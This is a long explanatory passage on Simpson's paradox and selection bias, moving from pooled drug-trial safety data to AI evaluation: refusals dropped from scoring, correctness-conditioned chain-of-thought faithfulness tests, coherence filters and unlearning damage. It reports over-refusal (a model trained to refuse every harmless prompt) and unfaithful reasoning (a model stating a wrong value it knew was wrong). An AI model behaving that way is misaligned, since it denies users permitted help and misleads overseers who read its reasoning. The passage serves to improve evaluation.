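Five years before the rosiglitazone analysis, Lièvre, Cucherat and Leizorovicz (2002) warned in *Pooling, meta-analysis, and the evaluation of drug safety* that drug companies usually summarised safety data by simply adding up results across trials. Real drug applications are confidential, so they made one up, with four placebo-controlled trials in high-risk patients and two larger trials against an existing drug in low-risk patients. Across all six trials, the adverse event occurred in 45 of 3,460 patients on the new drug and 19 of 1,460 on placebo, or 1.30% of each group. Yet within the placebo-controlled trials, the risk was 1.78 times as high with the new drug as with placebo. The low-risk patients had lowered the new drug's overall rate but not the placebo rate, because their trials had no placebo group.

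The same addition made the new drug look 5.2 times as risky as the existing one, when the ratio within trials was 2.2. A change in composition can therefore hide one harm and exaggerate another in a single file. Lièvre and colleagues asked regulators to require analyses stratified by trial, at least for events common enough to occur in nearly all trials.

The FDA's guidance *Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Clinical Trials* (2018) recommends such stratification. Researchers should compare patients on drug A with patients on drug B within each trial, and then combine the results. If they merge several doses, they should do so within each trial and still stratify. The guidance gives an example of four trials in which the two drugs carry identical risks. Simple pooling gives a risk of 12.8% for one drug and 6.2% for the other. This false side effect appears because most of the first drug's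 patients are in the only high-risk trial. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA still labelled it a draft in March 2026.

The example below comes from Nilsson (2024), *Common Mistakes When Pooling Clinical Trial Safety Data*, a talk at an FDA-hosted webinar. It appears to be adapted from the rosiglitazone data, since its arms are similar in size and its total event counts are exactly double.

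| Study | Placebo, events | Treated, events | Treated minus placebo (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 of 6,127 (0.72%) | 88 of 10,324 (0.85%) | +0.13 |
| 2 | 18 of 2,643 (0.68%) | 30 of 2,650 (1.13%) | +0.45 |
| 3 | 82 of 2,936 (2.79%) | 54 of 1,483 (3.64%) | +0.85 |
| Added up | 144 of 11,706 (1.23%) | 172 of 14,457 (1.19%) | −0.04 |

This is a full reversal, because the treated patients did worse in every study but very slightly better when the studies are pooled. In the decomposition, the rates contribute +0.33 points and the weights contribute −0.37.

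The harm also shows when we compare the treated patients' events with the number we would expect if the treatment made no difference. In study 3, treated patients were 33.6% of the total, so we would expect them to have about 46 of the 136 events, but they had 54. They had 88 events in study 1, where we would expect 83, and 30 in study 2, where we would expect 24. Across the three studies, they had 172 events, compared with about 153 expected. Nissen and Wolski's method is based on this kind of comparison. If we pool the three studies, treated patients are 55.3% of all patients and we would expect them to have about 175 of the 316 events, so the excess disappears.

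Nilsson advises reporting differences or ratios stratified by study, along with percentages adjusted so that each study counts equally in both arms. For this example the adjusted percentages are 1.36% for treatment and 1.05% for placebo, and the stratified odds ratio is 1.31.

Full reversals seem to be uncommon. Rücker and Schumacher checked 157 meta-analyses and found that simply adding the results together changed the direction of the effect in nine, although none of those nine effects was close to significant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports simulations in which at most about 3% of random tables contained a reversal, but adds that researchers can divide real data in many ways. A computer search through those divisions also tends to count the same reversal more than once. In *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025)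 found that between 20.3% and 47.8% of the reversals in their real datasets were redundant, for instance because two columns split the records identically. Even without a reversal, a change in weights can create or conceal a difference of several points.

### Which table to believe

The stratified results are clearly the better guide for the kidney stones and the drug trials, but they are not always better. Suppose the same numbers as in the kidney-stone table came from a trial that randomly assigned 350 patients to drug A and 350 to drug B, then grouped them by whether their blood pressure was normal or high after treatment. Drug A left 263 patients with high blood pressure, and drug B left 80.

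Within each stratum, drug A's patients recover more often. But drug A causes high blood pressure, which lowers the chance of recovery, and comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure removes this harm from the comparison. The pooled table is right here, because a new patient would do better with drug B, which has a recovery rate of 82.6% against 78.0% for drug A. No calculation on these numbers can show which of the two stories produced them.

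Simpson had already given two stories for one set of numbers. In the first, a medical one, 8 of 13 treated men survive (62%), compared with 4 of 7 untreated men (57%). Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients survive (44%), compared with 2 of 5 untreated patients (40%). When men and women are pooled, exactly half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive, but Simpson thought it would be wrong to call the treatment worthless when it helped both sexes.

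In the other story, the 52 cases are a pack of playing cards that a baby has been handling. Red cards stand for the survivors, plain cards for the treated cases, and court cards (kings, queens and jacks) for the untreated ones. Dirty and clean cards stand for the two sexes. Plain cards are red more often than court cards are, both among the dirty cards and among the clean ones. In the whole pack, half of each kind are red, so the correct answer is obviously that colour and rank are unrelated. The baby preferred red cards and court cards, so sorting the pack by dirt created an association between colour and rank.

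The difference lies in how the strata came about. A patient's sex can affect both the chance of treatment and the chance of recovery, while treatment does not change it. Dirt is a result of the features under study. The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this into a general rule, the back-door criterion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in full. To measure the effect of a treatment, we should stratify by variables that the treatment does not affect and that block every path by which something else could influence both the treatment and the outcome. We then average the results with the same weights for both treatments:

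effect = Σ *w<sub>s</sub>*(*a<sub>s</sub>* − *b<sub>s</sub>*), where *w<sub>s</sub>* is the share of stratum *s* in the whole population.

Of the 700 kidney-stone patients, 51% had small stones. With that mix, treatment A (open surgery) would succeed in 83.3% of cases and treatment B in 77.9%. The gap between these rates is the causal effect only if stone size was the only difference between the two groups of patients that affected success. If surgeons also avoided operating on frail people, for example, these figures would still overstate the benefit of open surgery.

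Pearl (2014) argues that Simpson's paradox seems paradoxical because people confuse the statement that treated patients recover more often with the statement that treating a patient makes recovery more likely. Combining groups can reverse the first but not the second, provided that the treatment does not change who belongs to which group. Philosophers still debate whether this explains why people are surprised. The practical advice to let knowledge of the subject guide the analysis is less controversial, and Hernán, Clayton and Keiding similarly argued in *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (2011) that the paradox disappears once analysts do this.

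A variable that the treatment affects can still matter for a narrower question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a birth control pill that promotes blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevents pregnancy, which causes clots too. A researcher measuring the pill's overall effect on clots should not stratify by pregnancy, but one interested only in the chemical's effect would need to hold pregnancy constant, which is difficult to do correctly.

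### The low-birth-weight paradox

Smoking during pregnancy tends to make babies smaller, and small babies are more likely to die. Yet among low-birth-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked have a lower death rate than those whose mothers did not, which makes smoking appear to protect small babies.

An invented example shows how it can happen even when smoking protects nobody. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 babies, whether or not their mothers smoke, have a serious condition that makes them small and often kills them. Smoking raises the death rate among these babies, doubles it among the others, and makes many more of the otherwise healthy babies small.

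| Babies | Mother does not smoke, deaths | Mother smokes, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with the condition | 40 of 200 (20.0%) | 50 of 200 (25.0%) |
| Small, otherwise healthy | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
| All small babies | 41 of 400 (10.3%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |
| Normal weight | 48 of 9,600 (0.5%) | 90 of 9,000 (1.0%) |
| All babies | 89 of 10,000 (0.9%) | 148 of 10,000 (1.5%) |

Half of the non-smokers' small babies have the condition, but only a fifth of the smokers' do. The row for all small babies therefore contains its own Simpson's reversal, in which smoking is harmful in both groups but looks beneficial when we combine them.

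This case shows that no general rule about how finely to divide the data is reliable. The total for all babies gives the correct direction, and so does the finest division, which separates babies with the condition from the rest. The intermediate division, by birth weight, is misleading because both smoking and the hidden condition affect birth weight. Recording birth weight more accurately would not help. Measuring the condition would fix the comparison, but many causes of low birth weight are unknown or missing from the records. Stratifying by a consequence of the treatment is therefore risky, even when that consequence is an important predictor of the outcome.

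### Odds ratios that change without any confounding

Odds ratios can differ between pooled and stratified data even without confounding, which occurs when something else that differs between the groups distorts the comparison. Suppose an intervention lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 50% on easy questions and from 50% to 10% on hard ones. The test has equal numbers of each, and the model answers the same questions with and without the intervention, so question difficulty does not confound the comparison. The odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 9 on both easy and hard questions, but by a factor of about 5.4 when the results are pooled.

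| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 50% | −40 | 0.11 |
| Hard | 50% | 10% | −40 | 0.11 |
| All | 70% | 30% | −40 | 0.18 |

The odds of a correct answer fall from 9/1 to 1/1 on easy questions and from 1/1 to 1/9 on hard questions, an odds ratio of 1/9 in both cases. Across all questions, the odds fall from 7/3 to 3/7, a ratio of 9/49. The intervention's effect therefore looks smaller in the pooled odds ratio than in either stratum, although the mix of questions has not changed.

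Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. It arises because odds are not proportional to probabilities, so the odds for a whole group are not the weighted mean of the odds in its parts. When the weights are equal, the pooled drop in accuracy and the pooled ratio of the two accuracies always lie within the range of the strata, and non-collapsibility cannot reverse the direction of an effect. It matters mainly to evaluators who use logistic regression, a common statistical model whose results are usually given as odds ratios. Adding question difficulty to such a model can change the estimated effect of an intervention even in a perfectly balanced test. In the rosiglitazone trials, heart attacks were so rare that odds and probabilities were almost the same, so non-collapsibility cannot explain the gap between 0.94 and 1.43.

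### Where the weights change in AI evaluation

Developers have the least control over the mix of requests when they compare live traffic before and after a release. Suppose a company measures the share of requests its system completes successfully. It then adds a safety filter that often interrupts biologists, and many of them stop using the service.

| Requests | Before, number | Before, success | After, number | After, success |
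|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20,000 | 60% | 5,000 | 50% |
| Other | 80,000 | 90% | 95,000 | 88% |
| All | 100,000 | 84.0% | 100,000 | 86.1% |

The success rate rises by 2.1 points although the service has become worse for both kinds of request. Changes in the rates contribute −3.0 points and changes in the weights contribute +5.1. With the old mix of requests, the success rate would have fallen by 3.6 points. The filter caused the change in composition by driving away the people it served worst. Reweighting to the old mix corrects the average for the requests that remain, but it cannot show how the system would have handled the requests that the departed biologists never sent. Those may be the ones it would have handled worst.

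Random assignment of users to the old and new versions removes most of this problem at the start, but a gradual release can bring it back. Suppose 10% of users get the filter in the first week and 90% in the second, and requests are harder in the second week. Pooling the two weeks gives the filtered group mostly hard requests and the unfiltered group mostly easy ones. Pooling drug trials with unequal arms is the same mistake. The remedy is to compare users within each week and then combine the two comparisons, as one would with the trials.

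Test sets can change too. If a benchmark's maintainers remove faulty questions or add harder ones, part of any difference in score between two models tested on different versions comes from the questions. An evaluator can separate out that part by comparing the models on the questions both versions share, but this requires the individual results, not just the published totals.

Even on a fixed test, the weights can change if some questions receive no score. A steered model might write longer answers and run out of time on more of the hardest mathematics problems. Averaging over the completed questions would then give those problems less weight than before the intervention. Mistral's badly formatted answers caused a small shift of this kind in the BBQ results. Evaluators also change the weights when they deliberately exclude responses, such as refusals, from scoring, and this alone can produce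 a reversal.

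## Scoring only the answers that were given, coherent or correct

Choosing which answers to score after a safety intervention can make a model look better when it has become worse. If the intervention makes the model refuse some questions and the evaluator leaves refusals out of the score, the scores before and after cover different questions, even though the evaluator asked the same ones both times.

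### A model that refuses the hard questions

Suppose a test has 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, and the model initially answers them all. After a safety intervention, it refuses 800 of the hard ones.

| Questions | Correct before | Answered after | Correct after | Accuracy on answered questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 1,000 | 850 | 85.0% |
| Hard | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 | 60 | 30.0% |
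| All | 1,300 of 2,000 (65%) | 1,200 | 910 | 75.8% |

After the intervention, accuracy on answered questions rises by 10.8 points, although it falls on both the easy and the hard ones. This is a Simpson's reversal. The test is unchanged, but hard questions make up half of the scored answers before the intervention and only a sixth afterwards. In Kitagawa's decomposition, the lower accuracy on easy and hard questions contributes −6.7 points and the change in the mix contributes +17.5.

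If refusals count as wrong, the model gets 910 of 2,000 questions right, or 45.5%, a fall of 19.5 points. *RefusalBench* (2025) similarly gives a score of zero when a model refuses a question answerable from the material provided.

Someone who already has an answer from the model and wants to know how likely it is to be right needs the 75.8%, while someone deciding whether to ask the model at all needs the 45.5%. People who worry mainly about errors may care more that the number of wrong answers fell from 700 to 290. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model has improved slightly, because right answers minus wrong ones rose from 600 to 620.

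Neither percentage measures how many of the questions the model can still answer correctly. Without the refusals, its accuracy on the whole test would be somewhere between 45.5%, if it got all 800 refused questions wrong, and 85.5%, if it got them all right.

### How far selection can move a score

A short formula gives the exact difference between a score on selected responses and a score on all of them. Let *Y* be 1 if a response succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *S* be 1 if the evaluator includes it and 0 if not. Write E for the average over all responses. The successes among the included responses are the cases where *Y* and *S* are both 1, so the selected mean is E[*YS*]/E[*S*]. Subtracting the full mean gives

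selected mean − full mean = E[*YS*]/E[*S*] − E[*Y*] = (E[*YS*] − E[*Y*]E[*S*])/E[*S*] = Cov(*Y*, *S*)/P(*S* = 1).

The covariance, Cov(*Y*, *S*), is positive if success and inclusion occur together more often than they would by chance. P(*S* = 1) is the selection rate, the share of responses that the evaluator includes. In the refusal example, with refusals as failures, the selection rate is 0.6 and the gap is

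(0.455 − 0.455 × 0.6)/0.6 ≈ 0.303,

which is the difference between 75.8% and 45.5%.

The same gap also equals the share of responses excluded times the difference in success rate between included and excluded responses. Excluding 2% of responses can therefore move a score by at most 2 percentage points, while excluding 40% can move it by up to 40. If included and excluded responses succeed equally often, the gap is zero no matter how many the evaluator excludes.

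Filtering answers before scoring distorts a before-and-after comparison only if it changes the two scores by different amounts. If a filter inflates both scores by 5 points, the difference between them is still correct. In the refusal example, the filter added nothing to the score before the intervention and 30.3 points to the score afterwards, which turned a fall of 19.5 points into a rise of 10.8.

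### Keeping only the correct answers

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured this gap in tests of written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers can read it for signs of trouble, but this helps only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Some researchers measure faithfulness only on questions the model answered correctly.

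Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones. They then changed one intermediate value and gave each model the edited problem separately. They counted a model as complying with the edit if it reached the new correct answer. A program calculated that answer, so they could measure compliance even when the model had got the original problem wrong. These are the results for GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI, on 1,000 problems.

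| Original problem | Complied with the edit | Did not comply | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 299 | 216 | 58.1% |
| Answered wrongly | 208 | 277 | 42.9% |
| All | 507 | 493 | 50.7% |

Keeping only the correct answers raises the score by 7.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 10.4. The formula gives the same result: (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515)/0.515 ≈ 0.074. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant. Two models answered every original problem correctly, so they had no answers to exclude and no gap.

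Difficulty explains part of the gap. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the problems with one editable operation and 30% of those with eleven, and it generally complied more often on the simplest problems. Pan and Pan grouped the problems by number of operations and split the covariance into a part between groups and a part within them. Differences between groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points, so more than half of it would remain if an evaluator compared only problems with the same number of operations. The 42.8% is imprecise (interval 26.8% to 69.1%) and depends on the grouping. The share was 26.6% when they grouped the problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer.

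The formula holds for any data, but the size of the gap may not carry over to other tests. The model saw each edited problem afresh, so compliance was close to a second test of arithmetic. It isn't surprising that a model does better on an edited problem when it solved the original. Pan and Pan did not test reasoning about ordinary-language questions.

This kind of selection could make a damaging intervention look good. Suppose an intervention cut a model's accuracy from 100% to 51.5% and left its compliance at 50.7%. If correctness and compliance were then correlated as they are in GLM-5.3, the faithfulness score on correct answers would rise from 50.7% to 58.1%, only because the model had become worse at arithmetic.

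Pan and Pan also checked which responses 18 papers had scored, and found that the choice sometimes varied within a single paper. Arcuschin and colleagues used only correct responses when they looked for shortcuts in competition mathematics, but used all retained pairs of questions in another analysis. Tutek and colleagues kept questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, whether or not the answer was right. Pan and Pan did not sample the papers at random, so we can't tell from their review how common each practice is. They recommend that researchers score every response where possible, and otherwise state which ones they scored.

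### Collider bias

Selection can also create a relationship between two things that are otherwise unrelated. This is called collider bias, and it arises when both of them affect whether a response is selected. (In diagrams of cause and effect, the arrows from the two causes collide at the variable used for selection.)

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It relies on its written reasoning for half of the 1,000, and it knows a shortcut to the answer, such as a memorised solution, for half of the 1,000. The two are independent, so each of the four combinations covers 250 questions. The model answers correctly if it can use written reasoning, a shortcut, or both.

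| | Relies on reasoning | Does not rely on reasoning | Share relying on reasoning, all questions | Share relying on reasoning, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a shortcut | 250, all correct | 250, all correct | 50% | 50% |
| Knows no shortcut | 250, all correct | 250, all wrong | 50% | 100% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 50% | 67% |

Among the correct answers, the model seems less likely to rely on its reasoning when it knows a shortcut. This relationship is absent from the full set. It appears because dropping the wrong answers removed the 250 questions for which the model had neither reasoning nor a shortcut to rely on. Removing them also raised the overall share of answers that relied on reasoning from 50% to 67%.

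The low-birth-weight paradox is another case of collider bias, because smoking and the hidden condition both make babies small. In the refusal example, the intervention and the difficulty of a question both affect whether the model answers. The full test is equally hard before and after the intervention, but the questions the model answers afterward are easier than those it answered before, which makes the intervention look better than it is.

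Pan and Pan did not establish that collider bias contributed to their 7.4-point gap. They detected no use of shortcuts in the main runs, though their detector could miss a model that silently copied a correct hint. In a separate, small experiment, they instructed models to rely on a stated value that was wrong. DeepSeek's v4-pro used that value and answered wrongly in all 12 cases they could score. In one case, a model worked out the correct value but still gave the stated one. An evaluator who scored only correct answers would discard that response, even though it is a clear example of unfaithful reasoning.

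### Incoherent text in safety scores

Some interventions damage a model so badly that it stops writing sensible text, and safety classifiers handle such text poorly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this in models they had fine-tuned on quizzes with one-letter or one-word answers. The models often replied to harmful requests with a single character, and Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning on a science quiz raised the rate of responses labelled harmful from 27.0% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think the single-character replies should have been labelled safe, because they say the replies showed a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety.

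Other classifiers make the opposite judgement. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), one standard classifier labelled 1.7% of the broken text harmful, while another labelled 98.3% of the same text harmful. A broken model can therefore look almost perfectly safe or almost entirely unsafe, depending on the classifier. The label "safe" can also mislead readers into thinking that the model recognised a harmful request and declined it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues advise evaluators to report perplexity next to every safety score. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and it is usually high for incoherent text.

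Many researchers remove incoherent responses before they calculate a score. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) does this for every result obtained under steering, and reports the share of responses that passed. Its automatic check rejects text that repeats itself, consists mainly of punctuation or has certain other faults. It also rejects anything under 15 characters, including a short refusal such as "No, I can't." *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) also reports the share it kept. In that paper, the filter made the measured loss of refusal behaviour smaller, so it can't have created the effect.

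But a coherence filter also selects responses after the intervention. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data and tested them for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour on unrelated questions. One model gave 150 responses to each of eight questions, 1,200 in total. A judge found 918 of them coherent and 54 of those misaligned, which is 5.9% of the coherent responses and 4.5% of all responses. If an intervention garbled those 54 responses and changed nothing else, the misalignment rate among coherent responses would drop to zero, just as if the model had learned to behave well. The share of coherent responses would fall only from 76.5% to 72.0%.

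Evaluators also have to choose a threshold for coherence. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) normally drops responses that score 50 or less out of 100, but raises the threshold to 99 in some tests to keep only clearly coherent answers. A stricter threshold removes more broken text, but the answers that remain may be less representative of all the model's responses.

The exclusions may matter little in practice, and evaluators can check whether they do. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measure eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning. They exclude incoherent responses for all eight. For behaviours such as hallucination they also exclude refusals, which contain no claim to check, but for dangerous requests they keep refusals and count them as good behaviour. When they recalculated their results using only items scored for both models,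 the new results correlated at 1.00 with the old ones across 752 comparisons. A correlation would not reveal a shift that affected all the results equally, but the exclusions did not change which models looked worse.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals from its main analysis and checks the results with a second analysis, which replaces each refusal with the most common response to the same item. If a conclusion changes between the two analyses, it depends on how the evaluator treats refusals.

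### Models that refuse everything

A safety test that contains only harmful prompts can also hide damage, even if it excludes no responses. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) came across this in a control experiment for *Safety Offset Learning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse 1,000 harmless prompts that had been reworded to make refusal more likely. One version of the model learned a single fixed refusal, and another learned 154 different ones. They then tested both on 520 harmful prompts and 200 ordinary harmless ones.

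| Model | Harmful prompts with no refusal | Mean harm score (1 is best, 5 is worst) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1.01 | 3.0% |
| Trained on one refusal | 0% | 1.00 | 100.0% |
| Trained on 154 refusals | 0% | 1.00 | 66.5% |

Both trained models get perfect safety scores. The first gives the same sentence to all 720 prompts, so its score doesn't measure whether it can recognise a harmful request. Wang and colleagues ran the experiment to test their theory about why fine-tuning weakens safety. The safety results matched their prediction, but they did not count this as support, because a model that refuses everything would match it for reasons unrelated to the theory.

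*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* avoids this problem by testing both harmless and harmful prompts and labelling each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. A model that refuses everything then does perfectly on the harmful prompts and as badly as possible on the harmless ones.

### BBQ's bias score

BBQ, the benchmark of questions about people, has a bias score that leaves out some answers by design. *PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation of the benchmark for Pakistan, gives the formula for disambiguated questions, where the story contains the answer:

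bias score = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers other than "unknown") − 1

The score is 1 if every person the model names fits the stereotype, −1 if none does, and 0 if half do. BBQ varies its stories so that the evidence supports the stereotype about as often as it contradicts it. A model that always reads the evidence correctly therefore scores about 0.

Suppose a model names a person in all 1,000 disambiguated questions, and 550 of its answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.10. After training against bias, it answers "unknown" 900 times, and 50 of the other 100 answers fit the stereotype. The score falls to 0, which looks like complete success, but the model now fails to use clear evidence in 90% of the questions. If 75 of those 100 answers had fitted the stereotype, the score would have risen to 0.50 and the model would have looked five times as biased as before, although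 it gave 75 stereotyped answers rather than 550.

For ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, BBQ multiplies the score by one minus the accuracy, which, as *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains, takes account of how often the model correctly avoided choosing a person. One minus the accuracy is the share of answers that name somebody, so the multiplication cancels the selective denominator:

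ambiguous bias score = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers

This version includes every answer, but it can still hide a loss of accuracy. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) points out that a model counts as unbiased if it always chooses "unknown" or if it names people but splits its guesses evenly. An intervention that turned the first kind of model into the second would leave the score at 0 while accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

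*BiasFreeBench* (2025) instead reports the share of all answers that are either "unknown" or anti-stereotypical, which would drop from 100% to 50% in this case. However, a model that always answers "unknown" would get a perfect score on this measure, just as it would on accuracy for ambiguous questions. For both kinds of question, readers need the accuracy and the number of "unknown" answers as well as the bias score.

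### Comparing questions that the model answers both times

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients die before a trial measures its outcome. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* describes a trial that measures quality of life after one year, which is undefined for patients who have died by then. Comparing only the survivors can make a treatment appear to lower quality of life when it harms nobody. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients would survive with or without the treatment, with an average quality of life of 70 either way. Another 20 would survive only with the treatment, with an average of 40, and the rest would die regardless. The average would be 70 among untreated survivors and 62.5 among treated survivors, even though the treatment saves 20 lives and makes no one worse off.

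In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a solution called principal stratification, which groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry*, a study of feeding tubes, lists the four groups for survival: patients who would live either way, only with the treatment, or only without it, and those who would die either way. Treatment does not change a patient's group, so researchers can use the groups like a characteristic recorded at the start, such as age. They then compare quality of life among the patients who would live either way. In the invented trial, the difference for these patients is zero.

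Each patient receives only one of the treatments, so nobody can check whether a treated patient who survived would have died without the treatment. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* warns that the method describes an unknown set of patients, which may be small or even empty, and that it relies on assumptions no experiment could disprove.

AI evaluators have an advantage because they can give the same question to the model with and without the intervention. If each version always responds to a question the same way, this paired evaluation shows directly which questions both versions answer. In the refusal example, suppose that before the intervention the model was right on 80 of the 200 hard questions it still answers.

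| Questions | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, answered both times | 1,000 | 900 | 850 |
| Hard, answered both times | 200 | 80 | 60 |
| All answered both times | 1,200 | 980 (81.7%) | 910 (75.8%) |
| Hard, refused afterwards | 800 | 320 | 0 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,300 | 910 |

On the 1,200 questions that the model answered both times, accuracy fell by 5.8 points. The apparent gain of 10.8 points disappears because both percentages now cover the same questions.

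The records could also have shown that the model had previously got only 60 of those 200 hard questions right. Its net accuracy on them would then not have changed, and the apparent fall from 40% to 30% would have come entirely from which hard questions it still answered. Separating easy questions from hard ones is therefore not enough to remove the effect of selection.

The comparison is simplest under greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026), each unsteered model's response to each of the 328 prompts was identical across three runs. Pan and Pan set the randomness to zero on commercial services, but some still returned different responses to the same request. Running each version twice would reveal this inconsistency.

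Many evaluators deliberately sample responses at random, and then a question no longer belongs to a fixed group. It has some probability *r* of getting an answer before the intervention and *r*′ afterwards. If the evaluator runs each version once, independently, the question enters the comparison with probability *rr*′, and a second pair of runs will select a different set. Let *a* and *a*′ be the model's accuracy on the question when it does answer, before and after. In a large test, the comparison then estimates

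Σ *rr*′(*a*′ − *a*) / Σ *rr*′, with the sums taken over all questions.

Every question has the same weight before and after the intervention, so the mix of questions still cannot distort the comparison. But questions that the model often refuses count for little. Selection can also occur within a question. If the model tends to refuse on exactly the runs where it would have answered wrongly, *a*′ will be too high.

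Repeated sampling helps because it shows how often a model answers each prompt. Domingues and colleagues generate ten responses to each free-form prompt, which is enough for a rough estimate. Keeping only the questions answered all ten times would be unwise, because a question that the model answers 90% of the time would pass that test only about 35% of the time.

Even with perfectly repeatable responses, the comparison leaves out the questions the model has started to refuse. In the refusal example, the model lost 390 correct answers, and 320 of them were on those questions. A developer who reported only the fall of 5.8 points would leave out most of the loss. If an intervention made a model refuse nearly everything, the comparison might cover only a handful of questions and show no loss. The number of questions compared and the number of correct answers lost to refusals therefore belong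 next to the result.

Users also can't tell from the comparison what to expect from their next question. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* cites a similar objection in medicine, that doctors cannot see which group a patient belongs to when they choose a treatment. A hospital choosing between two versions of a model likewise can't know in advance which of its doctors' questions both would answer. It also needs to know what share of all its doctors' questions each version answers correctly.

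## Where unlearning and steering do their damage

Stratified results reveal a local harm only if one of the strata covers the material that was harmed. MMLU is divided into school and professional subjects, which suit a test of general knowledge but were not chosen to cover the material around whatever a developer might later remove. Evaluators therefore need some idea of where damage is likely before they test. Closeness to the target is a fairly good guide for unlearning, where damage tends to be worst on nearby material, but a poor one for steering.

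### Forget sets and retain sets

Many researchers test an unlearned model on the same two kinds of text that developers use to train it, a forget set (also called the unlearn set) and a retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses papers and documents on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity as the forget set, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. It measures what the model has kept by its average accuracy on MMLU.

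Most of Wikipedia has nothing to do with viruses or hacking, so a model could predict WikiText perfectly well after losing much of its ordinary virology. Target-adjacent questions, such as how vaccines work, belong to neither set and need a third one of their own. Feng and colleagues build one into their definition of what unlearning should achieve. Among the methods that suppress the target well enough, and leaving cost aside, they prefer the one with the smallest value of

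distortion on retained queries in general + *λ* × distortion on target-adjacent queries

where distortion is the average distance between the model's responses before and after. If *λ* is zero, the adjacent queries count only for their small share of the general ones. A larger *λ* gives them extra weight, but somebody has to choose it, and the formula offers no help with that.

### What RMU does to nearby subjects

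The best-known test of this kind of unlearning is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so a lower score after unlearning is better.

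RMU trains the model to produce meaningless activations when it reads forget texts and to keep its old activations when it reads retain texts. If *h* and *h′* are the activations at a chosen layer before and after training, RMU minimises the average of

‖*h′*(forget text) − *c u*‖² + *b* ‖*h′*(retain text) − *h*(retain text)‖²

where *u* is a random direction, *c* sets how far to push and *b* sets how much retention counts. Nothing in the first term separates the dangerous details of a forget text from the ordinary biology around them. A harmless question that looks enough like the forget texts may therefore set off the same meaningless activations.

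*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested for this with three sets of questions. The target set was WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, the adjacent set was college biology, virology and computer security from MMLU, and the general set was MMLU's other 54 subjects. The paper applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model on each set, where guessing would score about 25%.

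| Questions | Before | After RMU | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 69.8% | 32.9% | −36.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 44.2% | 25.9% | −18.3 |
| College biology and virology (adjacent) | 77.5% | 60.0% | −17.5 |
| Computer security (adjacent) | 75.0% | 50.0% | −25.0 |
| Other MMLU subjects | 65.7% | 64.7% | −1.0 |
| All of MMLU | 66.3% | 64.3% | −2.0 |

With only the WMDP scores and the MMLU average, RMU looks like a success that cost two points. The adjacent rows show much larger losses. The figures fit a test with 20 questions from each MMLU subject, 1,140 in total, of which the three adjacent subjects supply 60. On those 60 questions the model went from 46 correct answers to 34, a fall of 20 points, so the overall change breaks down as

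(60/1,140) × (−20.0) + (1,080/1,140) × (−1.0) ≈ −1.05 − 0.95 = −2.0

About half of the overall loss came from a twentieth of the questions.

Sixty questions is a small sample, but Ataee and Triantafillou also give results for every question in the three adjacent subjects. Those results don't include the unaltered model. But three of the unlearning methods they tested (ATU, Obliviate and RSV) barely changed this model, so the scores from those methods can stand in for its original scores.

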